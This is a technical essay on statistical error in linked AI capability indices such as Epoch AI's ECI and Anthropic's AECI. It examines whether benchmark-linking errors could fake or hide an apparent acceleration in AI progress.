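
The early trend may be slower because frontier models improved more slowly before 2023, or because the early part of the scale is compressed. A little algebra shows why we can hardly distinguish these two causes from the scores.

Let c be the capability level at which the early data join the rest. Now stretch everything below c by a factor k, so that a model's capability becomes c + k(C − c) and a benchmark's difficulty becomes c + k(D − c). At the same time, divide the slopes of the early benchmarks by k. For an early model on an early benchmark, the formula now contains

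(α/k) × k(C − D) = α(C − D)

which is the same as before, so the predicted score is the same too. Later models on later benchmarks don't change at all. Only two groups of scores can reveal the stretch: those of early models on later benchmarks and those of later models on early benchmarks. Most of these are close to 0% or 100%, where the prediction barely depends on k.

For example, if c is GPT-4's position and k is 1.6, GPT-3 moves from 1.01 down to 0.64, and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 becomes as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The evidence against this version of history comes from informative scores near the join, which are scarce.

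If researchers chose k by assuming that progress was steady and picking the value that makes the line straight, the resulting series couldn't be evidence about whether progress was steady. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem because their fit doesn't use release dates.

More overlapping models at the join would help, but not if their scores are unreliable. When Ho and colleagues relaxed their rule that each model must have more than three benchmark scores, most estimates stayed similar, but more of them were implausibly high or low. Old models often have few scores, so a series that reaches further back has to accept more of these unreliable estimates or leave those models out.

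### Where a chain is weakest

An appendix chart in the paper by Ho and colleagues shows how many models each pair of benchmarks has in common, with the benchmarks ordered by release date. In such a chart, entries near the diagonal represent links between benchmarks from the same period, and entries far from it represent direct links across many years. A band of low numbers would mark a weak point in the chain.

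But the chart counts every shared model, including those that scored close to 0% or 100% on one of the two benchmarks. Release dates also don't reliably show where a benchmark belongs in the chain. ARC-AGI came out in November 2019, four months after WinoGrande, yet its difficulty on the ECI scale is about 145, between the capabilities of o1 and o3. A more useful chart would order the benchmarks by difficulty and count only models that score between 10% and 90% on both benchmarks being linked.

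The series may be weak between BIG-Bench Hard in October 2022 and OSWorld in April 2024, because the only new benchmark in the dataset between them is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Older benchmarks that were still difficult, such as ARC-AGI, may partly fill the gap. If they don't, the links on either side of GPT-4 depend heavily on a few benchmarks.

Removing benchmarks at random, as in the experiment described earlier, is a reasonable check on the trend since 2023, and the spread of about 20% either way is close to the 25% that the combined formula gives for three links at two standard errors. But random removal doesn't test the reach of a series well, because it usually leaves some benchmarks in every period, so the chain rarely loses all its links at one point. Researchers could test reach by removing the benchmarks around a suspected weak point and measuring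 how far the models on either side move relative to each other.

The current ECI is much larger than the 2025 dataset but reaches no further back. According to Epoch AI, it covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and leaves out models from before 2023 because their data are sparse. The benchmarks include LAMBADA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU and several others from before 2023, but the index lacks old models with enough scores on them.

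The source of the scores also changes along the chain. For most of the old question-answering tests, the ECI uses results that developers reported themselves, while many of the newer results come from Epoch AI's own tests or from independent leaderboards. Developers can choose which results to publish and how to run the tests. If these choices inflate early scores more than recent ones, early models look too capable and total progress looks too small.

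Weak models are hard to place even when they are recent enough to include. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1, which lies between the two anchor models. Among four models released between February and April 2023, it is 9 points wide for the March version of GPT-4, 12 for LLaMA-65B and 18 for LLaMA-7B. For the fourth, the small model stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, it runs from 33 to 72, which is about three years of frontier progress. How far back a series can reach therefore depends on distance in capability as well as in time, and a series that extends back to GPT-2 would have to measure models at least as weak as some of these.

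### Splitting capability into four skills

Only 6% of the possible scores were available for the four-axis index of 2026. Repeated runs of the fit at first produced two different sets of skills, because the scores alone didn't determine which set was right.

The index needed two additional assumptions to produce consistent skill estimates. One fixed the order of some groups of human test-takers, for example by requiring experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The other favored estimates in which each model improves on the previous release in its family, with a larger expected gain after a longer interval. The data could override this assumption, but if a model has few scores, its position partly reflects the expectation of steady improvement.

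Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed 18 older or small models differently from the other six on the skill that covers long practical tasks. Nine small models from 2023 and 2024 moved down, nine models from 2022 and 2023 moved up, and the frontier models stayed where they were. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so this linked scale is stable at the recent end but ambiguous further back.

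The two versions also give different estimates of human skill. On average, the human groups were 2.7 units lower on this skill in the four runs that differed from the rest. This shifts forecasts of when AI models will overtake human experts by months or years, even though the estimates for the AI models used in those forecasts haven't changed.

The index leaves the skill based on older question-answering tests out of its forecasts because recent models' positions on it come mostly from built-in assumptions. The index still places people ahead of AI models on this skill, but frontier models have no scores on the tests that best define it. Running current models on those tests would replace the assumptions with data, although many scores would be close to the maximum.

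### What published error bars leave out

In the paper by Ho and colleagues, each error bar shows how far one model's capability, or one benchmark's difficulty, can move before the overall misfit rises by 5%. The paper's description of the bars doesn't mention refitting the other values after the move. If those values stay fixed, the bars leave out the error that accumulates along the chain, so they aren't enough to judge how far to trust the series.

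In the example with Easy, Middle and Hard, New's capability and Hard's difficulty could both be 0.5 too high without changing New's predicted score. An error in a link shifts values together in this way, so changing one value at a time can't show it. In the resistor picture, keeping all the other values fixed is like connecting every benchmark directly to the anchor.

A model's full error can be much larger than its error when benchmark difficulties are fixed. A model with four informative results has an error of 0.1 when the difficulties are fixed, wherever it is in the chain. If nine links, each with an offset error of 0.1, separate its benchmarks from the anchor, the full error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32.

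The paper's error bars may be too short far from the anchor but too long near it, because a 5% rise in misfit is a generous threshold. With 1,324 scores and 253 free parameters, moving one value by one standard error, with the others fixed, would raise the misfit by only about 0.1% under the usual least-squares assumptions. A 5% rise corresponds to about seven such standard errors. The bars are useful for showing how tightly a model's own scores constrain its estimated value, but they aren't confidence intervals for comparisons across the chain.

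The current ECI handles this better because its intervals show the range of values that the joint fit allows, including the effect of capabilities, difficulties and slopes shifting together. These shifts are substantial, and the three correlate so strongly that Epoch AI had to adapt its sampling procedure to explore them efficiently.

However, the intervals are only as reliable as the method's assumptions. The method treats the noise in different scores as independent, so it doesn't account for models from one developer deviating from their predicted scores in the same direction. It also assumes that one capability number and a logistic curve are adequate to describe the scores. The intervals don't include link bias or gradual changes in what the benchmarks measure. They also don't account for mistakes in an answer key until someone finds them, as happened with FrontierMath.

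The four-axis index has another gap of this kind. Its headline forecasts come from the six runs that agree, so their intervals cover only the uncertainty within one version of the scale. The alternative version appears separately, and someone who read only the headline intervals would miss the disagreement about the older models and the human groups.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. For each model, it combines about 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark difficulties and slopes with ten random resamplings of the model's scores, which gives 10,000 estimates. The resulting intervals include uncertainty about the benchmarks. The method also scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI, so a reader can use the indices to see whether one family of models has become relatively better at mathematics, but not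 whether AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in software engineering since 2023, however narrow the intervals are.

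## Whether chain error can imitate or hide an acceleration

Claims that AI progress has sped up rely on comparing the slope of a capability series in two periods. Models from the two periods were mostly tested on different benchmarks, so the comparison depends heavily on the links between those benchmarks. An error in one link can create an apparent change of pace or hide a real one, even if it barely affects the estimate of total progress.

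### How link errors change the pace

Suppose a series lasts n years, with one link a year, and we compare the average pace in its first half with the pace in its second half. Each half has n/2 links, so its total change has an offset error of σ√(n/2). Dividing by n/2 years gives an error of σ√(2/n) in the slope. The halves use different links, so their variances add, and the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of

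√2 × σ√(2/n) = 2σ/√n

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.1 capability units a year for a four-year series and 0.05 for a sixteen-year one.

Unit errors affect the ratio of the two slopes, because each one stretches only the part of the chain beyond its link. At the start of the chain, such an error stretches both halves almost equally, and at the far end it stretches only the last part of the second half, so in either place it changes the ratio little. In the middle, it stretches nearly all of the second half and little or none of the first. With four links and equal progress per link, the logarithm of the slope ratio is wrong by about

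¼ε₁ + ¾ε₂ + ¾ε₃ + ¼ε₄

With four links, the variance is 1.25s², and the two middle links contribute 90% of it. For any even n, the variance is s²(n/3 − 1/(3n)), so the standard error is about s√(n/3). If s = 0.1, the standard error is about 12% for four links and 23% for sixteen. A longer series therefore measures a change of pace more accurately if offset errors dominate, but less accurately if unit errors do.

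An offset error moves every model beyond the link by the same amount, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph. A unit error changes the slope from that point on, which looks like a real acceleration or slowdown.

A constant link bias adds the same amount to both slopes, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. But if developers began tuning models to benchmarks halfway through the series, and this added 0.12 units to each later link, the second half would appear to rise 0.12 units a year faster. A constant bias per link can have the same effect if benchmarks start being replaced more often, because each year then contains more links.

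### The breakpoint of April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of frontier models. They estimated the date where the lines meet as part of the fit, and it came out as April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. The table shows how many standard errors separate this result from no change, for a series with four links and one kind of error at a time.

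| Error per link | Distance from no change, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Offset error, σ = 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Offset error, σ = 0.18 | 1.9 |
| Offset error, σ = 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Unit error, s = 0.07 | 8 |
| Unit error, s = 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Unit error, s = 0.3 | 1.9 |

Four links are slightly too many, because the data cover just under three years. With three links, the 3.4 in the first row falls to 2.9.

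An offset error of 0.3 is implausibly large. If each result has noise of 0.2 units, even a link based on a single overlapping model has an error of only 0.28. More realistic values range from 0.1, for eight independent models, to 0.18, for eight models with correlated misses. Offset errors alone would therefore have to be unusually large to produce the whole change.

Plausible unit errors are harder to determine. The 0.07 from Costa's two links may be too low for less similar tests. But if s were 0.3 throughout, the overall rate of progress would be uncertain by about ±60% at two standard errors, three times the spread that Ho and colleagues found when they removed benchmarks at random. Their test may understate the error, but it suggests that s is closer to 0.1 than to 0.3.

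The links that matter most may be less accurate than average, though. New benchmarks were scarce before April 2024, and then 22 were released by June 2025, so the supply changed at almost the same time as the measured pace. If the two middle links have unit errors of 0.3 and the outer two have errors of 0.07, the change is 2.1 standard errors from zero. An acceleration is still more likely than not in that case, but the evidence for it is no longer strong.

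Chain error makes the size of the acceleration much less certain than its existence. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.07, the range within two standard errors of 1.95 runs from about 1.2 to 3.1. With s = 0.2, it runs from 1.0 to 3.7. These ranges leave out the scatter of individual models around the trend, which adds uncertainty.

The same errors can hide an acceleration. If the true pace of progress doubled, a series with σ = 0.1 and s = 0.07 would show a ratio below 1.5 about one time in nine. With s = 0.2, this would happen almost one time in five.

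When Ho and colleagues extended the series to the years before 2023, which lowers the overall slope, they found an acceleration of about 1.7 times in mid-2024. This result shares most of its data with the first one, including the links around 2024, so it is only a weak check.

### How often the method gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, where they knew whether an acceleration had happened. Capability in the simulation rises by about 0.55 units a year until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises several times as fast. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the original pace. The paper's example has 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the analysis keeps only scores between 5% and 95%.

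The method then estimates capabilities from the scores, selects the frontier models and fits two connected lines to them. It reports an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes exceeds a threshold. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

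When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

A positive result is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise that chance only to 40%. The figure would be 64% with the lowest false-positive rate and 32% with the highest. On the historical data, the measured ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2, so the method did not detect an acceleration. But a threshold of 2 would miss a true doubling about half the time.

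The simulation leaves out most of the errors that accumulate along a chain:

- It gives each model one capability, which determines its results on every benchmark. The noise the paper describes is in the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties, so a model's noise is the same on every test and cancels when that model links two of them.
- Any two benchmarks share about 38 models before the extreme scores are removed, because models take tests at random, whereas many real pairs share few models or none.
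- No developer's models are better at software than at images, nobody tunes a model to a test, and the benchmarks never change what they measure.

The false positives therefore probably come from fitting a flexible line to a small number of scattered frontier models. Real link errors would add more false positives and make it difficult to detect an acceleration within three months. If progress doubles from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year, the frontier is only 0.14 units above the old trend after three months. Overestimating a single new benchmark's difficulty by 0.14 units could have the same effect, and such errors are common with σ = 0.1.

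### Time horizons and the possibility of a shared artefact

METR's time horizons seem to confirm the acceleration. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which METR found that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold acceleration. Epoch AI later estimated that growth in time horizons sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024, and growth in the ECI by 90%, starting in April of that year.

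The confirmation has some value because time horizons don't depend on the difficulty offsets between AI benchmarks. However, the two series describe many of the same models, and a linear regression on Ho and colleagues' capability estimates explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. If something other than general capability changed those models' scores, both series could bend together.

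Critics have suggested a way that chain error could imitate an acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived around 2024. In the same period, benchmark makers released many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which these models are especially good at. The newer tests also tend to separate models more sharply. If the fit doesn't fully account for that, the same improvement in capability looks larger on the newer part of the scale.

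METR's tasks may have a similar join. The shortest are single software actions that take seconds or minutes, and most of the longer ones are complete projects from a different collection. Every doubling of human time counts as an equal step on the time-horizon scale. If each doubling adds less difficulty among the longer tasks, a steadily improving model will pass through them faster, and its time horizon will appear to accelerate as it moves from one collection to the other. Changing the tasks can have a large effect. The 26% increase in measured growth between METR's two versions is more than half of the 40% acceleration that Epoch AI found.

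The best test would be a single benchmark that separates models well both before and after 2024, because it needs no links. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes one, WeirdML, alongside three measures that are not based on a single benchmark: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Those three gave strong evidence of acceleration. WeirdML showed no sign of it, and a single straight line fit its results best.

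This is what the critics would expect, but Epoch AI gives two other possible explanations. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test was unlikely to detect a change. The WeirdML result weakens the case for a general acceleration, but it doesn't show that linking the benchmarks caused the acceleration in the ECI.

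The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may really have accelerated in those areas and continued at its old pace elsewhere. If so, an index that shifted towards mathematics and programming over the same period would overstate the general acceleration, even if its links were perfectly accurate.

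### What Epoch AI's later analyses add

With more data, Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. These rates equal roughly 0.33 and 0.63 capability units a year, close to the slopes in the original paper. Some agreement is expected because both analyses use the same approach and much of the same data. Epoch AI extended the series back to December 2021 for this comparison and warned that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Some of the evidence for the slower pace therefore comes from the least reliable part of the chain.

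The 2026 report compares eight types of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, by fitting each to the earlier part of the data and measuring how well it predicts the next six months. On the three accelerating measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't determine an exact growth rate.

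Testing predictions on later data protects against fitting a curve to random scatter, but not against fitting it to link errors, because the later values come from the same linked scale. If the scale is stretched from 2024 onwards, a curve fitted to the stretched values will predict the next few months well.

The jump could also explain why the first analysis found a breakpoint in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Two connected lines can't represent a jump, so the second line has to start rising early to reach the models that came after it. In a post about the original paper, Epoch AI acknowledges that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

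Epoch AI's more recent trend data show gains of 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The ratio is 2.3, which is within the chain-error range around the original ratio of 1.95.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

A slope ratio has since become part of a safety assessment. In the system card published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, called AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted the internal and public results together but describes the link between them as sparse, with few overlapping evaluations and models. It warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

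To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fitted two lines to the models that had advanced its own frontier, with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview in turn. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint.

The sparse join between internal and public tests could distort this ratio if it falls within the series of Anthropic's frontier models. That would happen if the older models' positions depended more on public results and the newer models' positions more on internal results. An error in the offset between the two sets of tests could then look like a change of pace. If all the models took mostly the same internal tests, the error would shift them together and leave the ratio unchanged.

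The short period after the breakpoint is a bigger problem. A discussion on the writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter included an estimate that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months, a ratio of 2.7. An offset error of 0.1 capability units in this model's position, equivalent to 2.2 months of progress, would change the ratio by 1.0 in either direction. Over a full year, the same error would change it by only 0.18.

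Anthropic's estimate of the model's position on the scale was uncertain because most of its benchmarks were too easy, leaving few at the right level. To measure the uncertainty, the company repeated the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got large error bars. It also refitted the scale as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like an acceleration when it came out. This check is useful because scores near zero on new benchmarks can make the newest models look too strong. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

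Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up but that AI assistance had not doubled the pace. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based partly on interviews with the people involved. Anthropic could not have determined the cause of the gains from the slope ratio, even with a perfect scale.

The discussion on Todd's newsletter also shows how much the comparison group matters. On a chart that converted the same Anthropic data (AECI) to the public ECI, the model appeared to be on trend. A straight-line conversion can't change the ratio between two of Anthropic's own slopes, so the difference must come from comparing the model with a different trend, such as one that includes OpenAI's and Google's models, or from a conversion that isn't a straight line.

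By November 2026, more data from after the change was available. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal evidence at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This would be a further acceleration after the one in 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

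Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end is well below the confidence interval, which suggests that the choice of analysis matters at least as much as random error. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

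The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with different selections of models. In one alternative explanation that also fits the data well, there is a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. An offset error between the benchmarks for older and newer models would produce the same kind of jump, but it wouldn't explain the steeper slope afterwards.

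Outside researchers can't easily test these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The exact ratio can matter when a company reports on risk. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If such an indicator comes from a linked series, METR's wording is better, because ordinary link errors are far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.
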